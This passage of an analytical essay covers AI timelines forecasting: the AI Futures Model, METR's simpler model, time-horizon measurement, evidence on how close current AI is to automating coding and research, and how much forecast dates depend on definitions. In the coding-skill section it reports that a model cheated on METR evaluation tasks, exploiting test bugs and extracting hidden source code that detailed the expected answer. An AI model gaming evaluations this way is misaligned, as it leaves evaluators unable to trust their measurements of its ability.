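The biggest correction was for diminishing returns. The first version assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. In the revised version, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same amount of progress, so a constant speed-up gradually loses its effect. This change alone made the predicted date 13 months later in the time-horizon model and 8 months later in the benchmarks and gaps model.

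Lifland also changed when superexponential growth begins, so that a simulation could start with constant doubling times and switch to shrinking ones at a longer horizon. titotal calculated that about 90% of simulations would eventually switch, and saw no new argument for this. The revised version did vary the rate at which doublings get faster, which the original had fixed at 10%.

### The AI Futures Model

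The December 2025 model replaces both methods with one simulation of an AI company's research, which uses the same equations in all three of its stages. The first stage ends at the automated coder (AC), the second ends at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the third continues towards artificial superintelligence (ASI).

The simulation tracks effective compute, E, from training compute C and software efficiency S:

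E = C × S

AI can do a given coding task once E passes the level that the task requires, and it gets more efficient at the task as E grows further. The model adds human and AI labour within each task, then combines all the tasks into total coding labour L:

L = [average of (human labour + AI labour)^(−2) over all tasks]^(−1/2)

With an exponent of −2, extra work on one task makes up for only a little of the missing work on another, so the tasks that AI can't do yet limit the total.

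The CES formula then combines coding labour with K, the compute for experiments, to give the rate of experiments, X. Both inputs have diminishing returns:

X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The power of 0.5 on L carries over the assumption that doubling workers' speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number. Research taste, T, multiplies the result, and the product drives software efficiency:

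dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

The larger β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Better software raises E, AI takes over more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

#### Where the definition of AC enters

These equations don't include a milestone, so the forecasters have to decide how much effective compute an AC requires. In December they based this on time horizons. The model fits how horizons have grown with effective compute and extends that trend to the horizon length the forecasters think an AC needs. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement. The model then fits a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, so that it agrees with today's estimated uplift and reaches 100% at the requirement. The predicted date of AC is when simulated effective compute reaches the requirement.

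By then, Lifland's median for the required horizon had grown from 10 years to roughly 130 years of work. Going from 15 minutes to 130 work-years takes 20 doublings. If every doubling requires the same growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, all 20 together require 20 times as much growth as the first. If each requires 10% less growth than the one before, the total is 8.8 times the first.

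For this reason, the date depends heavily on one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The later date comes from assuming that the trend is exponential in effective compute, which is not an extreme assumption.

How much this change matters depends on the model's other settings. When Kokotajlo made the same change to his version, AC arrived five years later, in 2034. With a doubling time of about 4 months, which is closer to the recent pace, it arrived in 2030. He wasn't sure it made sense to keep the required horizon fixed, because someone who expects an exponential trend also interprets long horizons differently.

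Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about how long a time horizon an AC needs. In a later clarification, the AI Futures Project attributes part of the disagreement to how they count time on tasks that many people do in parallel. Kokotajlo also thinks an AC may only need a horizon long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which its horizon always grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do. A colleague who summarised this argument said they did not fully understand it.

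#### From AC to SAR and ASI

After AC, the model depends mainly on research taste, which it measures in standard deviations from the median human researcher at the company. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. AI's position on this scale rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. At z standard deviations above the median, taste is worth

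T = 3.7^(z/3.1)

times the median researcher's. An AC with median taste therefore has to climb 3.1 standard deviations to become a SAR. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has to reach 9.3, where the formula gives about 51 times the median, if the pattern from the human range continues that far.

The time from AC to SAR depends on how good an AC's taste already is, how quickly taste improves with effective compute, and how much the automated coding speeds up research. Forecasters estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this rate was about 30% higher than Lifland's, so the two could agree on the date of AC and still expect SAR at quite different times.

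Improvements in taste alone keep progress accelerating if m, the number of doublings in taste for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β. In the median case m is less than β, so each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In the model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and only 17% of the new simulations accelerate at least that quickly. Growing compute supplies, which the old model left out, still speed up the later stages.

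The definition of ASI affects the predicted date less than one might expect. The model simulates AI research, and the forecasters say its conversion from research ability to ability at every other cognitive task is very rough.

#### Five years without a new definition

The AI Futures Project also used the new model to predict SC, the same milestone the old model predicted, so the two can be compared directly. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The project attributes about two of these five years to weaker help from AI before SC, partly from fixing the old model's coding error and adding the diminishing returns it left out. It attributes about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and counting compute for experiments as an input.

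### Anchoring on uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the effective compute for AC. Its forecasters were unsure which horizon corresponds to AC, and thought that perhaps no finite horizon does.

They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simple version of this method, the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at AC and D the doubling time of the gain, the wait is

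D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of 5 months, which together give 21 months. Using the full model's median uplift at AC, which is 32, would add only three and a half months. The required uplift therefore affects the date much less than the required horizon does.

Today's uplift matters more. The table keeps the 5-month doubling time and changes the other two numbers.

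| Uplift today | Source of the figure | Months to AC at 20 times | Months to AC at 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | 48 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate for all research labour | 24 | 27 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | 17 |

METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains. Better studies could narrow this range, but no study can establish whether an AC needs a horizon of one year or 130 years.

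The required uplift may be less certain than the forecasters suggest, though, because it depends on how well people and AI complement each other. Company B, a hypothetical company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI, has an uplift of only 2.5. By Kokotajlo's other figures, a company like that would be three months from AC. The model's figure of 32 follows from how it combines coding tasks, including the assumption that they hardly substitute for each other.

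Revenue is the third anchor. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess the annual revenue a company will have when it first has an AC, a figure that can't be derived from the definition of AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to customers or raises its margins.

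Each forecaster assigns weights to the three anchors, and the model mixes the results accordingly. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him basically the same date. This agreement is mild support for the date at best, because he chose the parameters for each anchor and all three feed into the same simulation of compute, labour and software. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but concede that they may have unconsciously favoured what they already believed.

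### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR wanted to know how much of the AI Futures Model's 33-parameter machinery its conclusions needed. In about 15 hours he built and wrote up a version with 8 parameters and no time horizons. It has two equations. In the first, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks that remain. When AI can do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. In the second equation, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute:

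f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / (C × S))^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises from there.

The main inputs are guesses drawn from other models and from conversations. The assumptions are that in January 2026 software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and AI could do 25% to 50% of the work, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. With these inputs, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (METR gives both the middle and the end of the year).

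This milestone differs from both AC and SAR. Kwa doesn't separate coding from research taste, because he regards early taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he leaves out the superhuman taste of later AI. Automation never reaches 100% in his model, so AI can't replace the whole staff. These assumptions are deliberately conservative, as is his decision to rule out superexponential horizon growth. But his formula also lets unlimited compute or labour produce unlimited progress, which isn't conservative.

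The choice of 99% affects the predicted date. Because the curve is S-shaped, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more growth in effective compute than going from 50% to 90%, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes nearly as much again. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, that last step means multiplying effective compute by about 700. At the growth rate of early 2026, this would take about two and a half years, although research should be much faster by then. A forecaster who wants AI to do everything would still have to choose a threshold below 100%, because the curve never reaches it.

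The simpler model is less sensitive to its other inputs. It predicts that AI research will be 99% automated by 2034 even if ideas get harder to find at almost the fastest rate Kwa considers. The date moves past 2036 only if automation also rises unusually slowly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model should predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion goes further than his model can support, because the model doesn't represent a researcher, and the last 1% of tasks could include the judgements that separate a SAR from a very good assistant.

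Kwa also offers an argument against the 2049 date. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the latter corresponding to an uplift of 1.6. If automation continued along the same S-shaped curve, it would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, compared with 130 years in the larger model. The argument is reasonable, but it uses only two points, and the first is a guess. A member of the AI Futures team doubted that uplift measurements were precise enough yet to narrow forecasts much, but thought they might be by the end of 2026.

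### Whether a horizon of years means anything

The task lengths in these forecasts are far beyond anything METR has timed. To measure a 10-year horizon, at least one person, and preferably several, would have to complete a 10-year task, and the evaluator would need many such tasks. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons by 2027, because each doubling makes the tasks and human comparisons more expensive. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or had begun to grow faster than that, which accounts for the difference between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2049.

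It is also unclear what a 130-year task would be, since no coder works for that long. It could be a project that takes 130 coders a year, which is a common size. If their combined labor counts, the horizon measures the ability to run a large project. If only the longest chain of dependent steps counts, the same project might take one work-year. The two readings differ by seven doublings, which take more than two and a half years at 4.5 months per doubling.

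Infinite horizons raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outdo people at tasks of every length, so its horizon should become infinite. But METR's measure depends on how often the AI succeeds, regardless of how often people would. An AI that beat every human at century-long projects but failed half of them would have a finite 80% horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in an April 2025 footnote but thought very long horizons would still somewhat support a superexponential curve.

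An AI's horizon can also vary greatly with the tasks and the required reliability. Redwood Research predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Even on these tasks, that AI would meet Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 work-months at 50% reliability but not at 90%.

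Even METR's measurements of shorter horizons have quirks that matter when extrapolated over 20 doublings. The people who did the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the short ones. METR's curve-fitting method can also occasionally give a model a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks and gets worse on none. Kokotajlo doubts that these problems make a large difference in practice.

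Time horizons are still a good way to compare models on tasks that people have done, and forecasting next year's horizon requires extrapolating only a few more doublings. Forecasting a date for AC or SC requires extrapolating much further. Lifland's original interval for the required horizon, from one month to 1,200 years, spans almost 14 doublings, or about five years at a constant pace. Assuming that doublings keep getting faster shrinks those five years to a little over one, but the required horizon remains just as uncertain, and nobody has observed the assumed trend at horizons that long.

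## How present systems measure against each part of the definition

In the spring of 2026, AI systems reached the limit of the time-horizon tests that most of these forecasts are based on. Evidence on the other parts of the definition is thinner, and much of it comes from AI companies. It suggests that AI is closest to a superhuman coder (SC) in coding skill and still well short in speed. AI's research taste, which a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also needs, looks weaker than its coding.

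### Coding skill

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the longest horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated with new models in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its present tasks. At the 80% reliability that Lifland and Jurkovic require of an SC, its horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by the futurist Ramez Naam.

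The 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so it doubled four times in a little over a year. That is somewhat faster than the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. Another six doublings would take it to Jurkovic's requirement of 240 hours, and a little over twelve would take it to Lifland's original requirement of 20,000 hours.

METR fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the data, and its position depends on a handful of results. Shorter horizons are more dependable. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January and remeasured 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

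The measurement becomes even less certain when a model cheats. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

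| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 21 months of progress at Lifland and Jurkovic's rate. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to nearly six working years, because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research.

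Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an SC, since code that passes its tests only by cheating is useless to a company. But it may understate the model's skill. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the instructions had been different.

A single time horizon also gives little information about which tasks a model fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that ran 30 copies of it would raise its chance of success only on the tasks with mixed results. A model that never finishes some tasks can't qualify as an SC by being faster on others.

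### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when grading covers the work as a whole.

Naam finds a much larger gap in figures from the companies' own work. In November, OpenAI updated its success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. From these, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

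Forecasters can estimate a new model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam found that such estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Lifland had allowed for a 20-fold gap when he set his ten-year requirement. If Naam is right, that allowance was too small, and using a factor of 33 instead would add about three months at a constant doubling time.

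He also found, more importantly for forecasts, that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had already read OpenAI's earlier figures as flat. If real work improves more slowly than benchmarks do, no fixed multiplier can convert benchmark results into performance on real work.

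OpenAI's figures are an imperfect measure of ability, though, because they rely on an AI classifier and depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate down. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence that agents are still unreliable in practice than that their ability has nearly stopped growing.

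### Research skill

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of research taste so far. The team worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public, so AI agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in tabular data that could make a model unreliable.

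An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days to work on it, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for running experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 surveyed collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators were more realistic about the research, giving it a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

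In Kokotajlo and Lifland's terms, the agents failed at experiment selection, though not at every part of it. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours it had left, concluding instead that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

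The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. Over many rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

An AI that is better at recognising weak research than at improving it could still be useful for training. If its judgements are reliable, a company could reward its agents for work that the AI reviewer rates highly. This would make it more likely that new training environments turn an SC into a SAR, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect in some cases. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so it didn't test whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

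Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its research had most of the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have come out since. It is also unclear how much a leading company depends on open-ended questions like these, because some of its research aims to improve a score that a program can measure.

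Agents do much better at research that a program can score. In an automated alignment project by Wen and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They reportedly outperformed humans in a limited comparison. A program could score each attempt, so the agents always knew whether they were making progress, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

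AI-written papers have also passed peer review. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence of research skill, because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

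Work inside Anthropic seems to follow the same pattern. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Speed and number of agents

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the provider and the setup. This speedup is well short of the 30 times the definition requires, and the definition compares agents with the company's best coder, who would probably finish sooner than the people METR timed.

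One of two Anthropic figures that look closer to the definition comes from a task in which Claude has to make the code for training an AI model run faster. Anthropic reports a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. The speedup measures how fast the finished code runs, so an agent that took a week to write it would get the same score as one that took an hour. To test the speed requirement, Anthropic would have to time Claude and the company's best coder as they worked towards the same result.

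The other figure is the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at the same time. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that would be 30 each, which is the number an SC requires. But the count leaves out how fast the agents work and how much compute they use, and both matter. It may also include subagents. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment could delegate work to subagents, so a single project can add several agents to a total.

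If a company had 30 agents per researcher, each five times as fast as a person, they would be worth 750 ordinary workers per researcher (30 × 5²) under the formula in Lifland and Jurkovic's correction. An SC workforce would be worth 27,000.

Thirty agents working around the clock would do 90 eight-hour days of work for every day a person works, compared with 3.1 at OpenAI in August. But OpenAI might have been able to run many more agents than its researchers had work for, and this part of the definition concerns only how many a company could run.

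### Share of the work

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment were too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright, so an index based on AI judgements could also be too high.

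Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data in a projection quoted by thezvi. He has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The trend may not continue that far, because companies probably automate the easiest projects first and the rest may depend more on research taste.

It also isn't clear how independently Claude works on the projects it leads, since Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Most of those projects may be less important ones, or Claude's supervisors may still do much of the thinking. A SAR would have to lead important projects too, without anyone making up for its weaknesses.

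Another Anthropic test measures how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Since the newer Mythos model scored lower, a difference of a few points probably doesn't mean much.

AI's share of the code is much higher than its share of the research. Google has reported that AI generates half of its new code, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's. But people at Anthropic still have to review the code, and their reviews have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

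Human review limits how fast a coding task can go. Suppose a job would take the top coder eight hours, and a person needs one hour to review Claude's version. Even if Claude writes the code instantly, the job goes only eight times as fast. To meet the SC's speed requirement, Claude would have to write and check the code in 16 minutes, so in practice nobody could review it by hand.

### More code than finished software

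If AI let companies finish software much faster, they should be releasing much more of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. In July, He and colleagues had also found that code volume grew far more than releases.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much faster coding could increase releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose 1.3-fold, coding would account for about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This estimate treats an increase in code as an equal increase in coding speed, which may overstate the speedup because some of the extra code may be of little use. It also assumes that developers don't reorganise their work when code becomes faster to produce. An AI company could do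 so, for example by testing more ideas. The studies also cover software in general rather than AI research.

The gap between effort and output may be just as large at Anthropic. In informal polls and interviews, employees using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If 12 were their true coding uplift, the automated coder (AC) would be about four months away by Kokotajlo's figures.

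But METR's estimates imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress only about 1.8 times as fast. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions, this corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.6, about half of the 5 they estimate for a superhuman coder.

The true multiplier could be lower. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Still, a company's overall pace is closer to what the multiplier is meant to measure than surveys of individual productivity are. METR's estimates suggest that by October Anthropic's models were already useful enough to change the pace of research, though none was an SC.

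### How to recognise the milestone

Existing benchmarks probably couldn't confirm that an SC had arrived, because earlier AI would already have reached nearly the maximum score. According to Anthropic, AI succeeded about 20% of the time on a test of reproducing published research in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a better model can't score much higher, so an SC could score about the same as its predecessor.

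The first SC would probably also be an internal model. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released by early November. Outsiders can't test such models without the company's permission, and published reports may give the wrong impression. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration under way.

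A company could test for a superhuman coder (SC) by timing its best coder and the AI on the same recent projects. These should include long projects with vague goals, and the AI's time should include any human review. The company would also need to check for cheating and measure how much compute each agent used, to see whether 5% of its chips could run 30 agents per researcher.

Companies could test for a SAR by adapting the NeurIPS experiment. They have plenty of unpublished research, so they could give an AI the question behind a project one of their best researchers had just finished. The AI would have to work without access to internal documents containing the answer, and the graders shouldn't know which results came from AI. If the project took the researcher six months, or about 1,000 working hours, a SAR would have to do equally good work in about 33 hours. The agents in the NeurIPS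 experiment had 144 hours and failed. A convincing test would need many questions from different areas, because doing well on a few could reflect luck or narrow expertise.

The pace of progress can only supplement such tests, because it can double without a SAR and might stay modest even with one. Progress 25 times as fast would be hard to explain without highly automated research, but a company would want to know well before then whether it had a SAR.

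There may be little time to find out. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the step from SC to SAR to take about four months. A similar assessment that began the day an SC arrived would take up more than half of that time. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could shorten the delay, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish enough evidence for others to check.

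## How far the date moves when the definition changes

Since April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland have each forecast dates for several milestones and revised most of those dates. Comparing one forecaster's dates for different milestones gives a rough idea of how much the dates depend on the definition, and comparing different forecasters' dates for the same milestone shows how much they depend on who is forecasting.

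### One forecaster, several milestones

The table below gives their median dates. A model output is what a simulation produces with the forecaster's settings. An overall judgement also accounts for what the forecaster thinks the simulation gets wrong or leaves out. The TED-AI dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which traces both forecasters' views back to 2018.

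| Made in | Milestone | Median date | Type of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland: 2027 and 2028 | Outputs of two models |
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland: 2030 | Overall judgement |
| April 2025 | SAR | Joint: July 2027 | Conditional on SC in March 2027 |
| April 2025 | SIAR | Joint: November 2027 | Conditional on SC in March 2027 |
| April 2025 | ASI | Joint: April 2028 | Conditional on SC in March 2027 |
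| April 2025 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo: 2028; Lifland: 2031 | Overall judgement |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland: 2029 and 2030 | Outputs of the revised models |
| December 2025 | SC | Lifland: December 2031 | Output of the new model at median settings |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland: late 2030 | Output of the new model |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 | Overall judgement |
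| January 2026 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo: December 2030; Lifland: January 2035 | Overall judgement |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Overall judgement |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo: about mid-2029; Lifland: about mid-2033 | Overall judgement |

According to the April 2026 update, both TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, so the last row shows the January dates minus that shift. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August 2026. Brendan Halstead, who joined the two forecasters in that update, gave AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. The August forecasts were still the latest on the AI Futures Project's blog in late November.

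Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR, SIAR and ASI dates on the assumption that SC would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. They weren't predicting a SAR by July 2027, and Lifland's own median for SC was three years later than the assumed date.

These conditional dates differ little between milestones, and going from SC to ASI adds only 13 months. The dates by which each milestone is 90% likely to have arrived differ much more. Those dates, which are the upper ends of the 80% intervals, are March 2028 for SAR, 2034 for SIAR, and after 2100 for ASI.

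The medians are close together because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to speed up enormously. They estimate that people working without AI would need about 4 years to get from SC to SAR (unless the first SC is already a SAR), 19 more to reach SIAR and 95 more to reach ASI. These roughly 118 years of human work fit into 13 months only because the progress multiplier rises from 5 to 2,000. If it stayed at 5, the work would take about 24 years, and ASI would arrive around the end of 2050. Two people who agree on every definition can therefore still disagree by decades about how far apart the milestones are, if they expect different speedups.

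Lifland's own forecasts show the same thing on a smaller scale. In January 2026 his median for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, mainly because he suspected that the model had undiscovered mistakes and that data might run short. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, which he thinks would speed up the later stages. AC and TED-AI are therefore about five and a half years apart in his model but only two and a half to three in his overall judgement.

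His December 2025 forecast for ASI differs from his model's in the same direction. The model's probability of getting from AC to ASI in under three years was 43%, and he raised it to 60%.

### One milestone, several forecasters

In April 2025, Jurkovic's median date for SC was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. These forecasts differ by five years for the same definition, while Lifland put only one year between SC and TED-AI.

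Much of the spread in the forecasters' dates comes from differences over how far AI must progress to become an SC, rather than how fast it was improving. Jurkovic and Lifland used the same doubling time for AI time horizons but required different horizons for an SC. If doubling times stay constant, that difference alone puts their dates 2.4 years apart. Lifland and FutureSearch agreed on when AI would saturate RE-Bench, but the model based on that estimate gave 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch, because FutureSearch expected larger gaps between saturation and an SC.

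Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can have late dates without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. They may just think that benchmarks are less informative about the milestone. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Forecasters who disagree in this way could see the same benchmark results for years without their views converging.

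The April 2026 forecasts make it possible to estimate how much the definition and the forecaster each contribute:

| | AC | TED-AI | Effect of changing the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | 1 year |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | mid-2033 | 3 years |
| Effect of changing the forecaster | 2 years | 4 years | |

Kokotajlo's date for AC and Lifland's for TED-AI are five years apart. Changing the definition first accounts for one of those years, and then changing the forecaster accounts for the other four. If the forecaster changes first, that accounts for two years and the definition for three. On average, the definition contributes two years and the forecaster three. No single split is correct, because the two men also disagree about how quickly AI would improve once it had automated coding, and that disagreement affects only the later milestone.

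The forecaster's share would probably be larger for two people who hadn't worked together. When drafting of the scenario began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. By January 2026, their medians were four years apart. Kokotajlo had moved later, first to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him, and then to the end of 2030, as progress fell behind the scenario's pace and the new model gave later dates than his intuition did. Lifland had moved earlier, partly, he thinks, because he spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI soon.

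It also isn't always possible to say which of two forecasters expects faster progress. One commenter on the April 2026 update had forecasts close to Lifland's overall, but expected AC earlier and TED-AI later than he did. The commenter's median for full automation of AI research was early 2031, with a 25% chance by mid-2028, although on reflection they thought their dates should be slightly later.

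### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Definitions matter much more in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median date is 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for AI automating every occupation. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an online explainer, notes that the survey's median for tasks had been 2059 a year earlier. A year of AI progress moved that date 12 years earlier, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it 69 years later. Combining the answers as if the two questions were the same gives 2073, which isn't the median for either.

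The dates also depend on how the survey question is phrased, even when the definition stays the same. According to the AI Futures Project, researchers gave very different forecasts when asked for the year by which a milestone would be, say, 50% likely than when asked for its probability by a certain year.

The survey also asked about AI researchers' own job, and the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do it by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In April 2026, Lifland gave TED-AI, which could do an AI researcher's job if cost didn't matter, about a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2033. The definition can't explain this difference, because TED-AI is the harder milestone. Some of the difference may reflect the three years between the forecasts. The survey's respondents also have a record of underestimating AI progress. In 2022, they didn't expect AI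 to be able to write simple Python code until around 2027.

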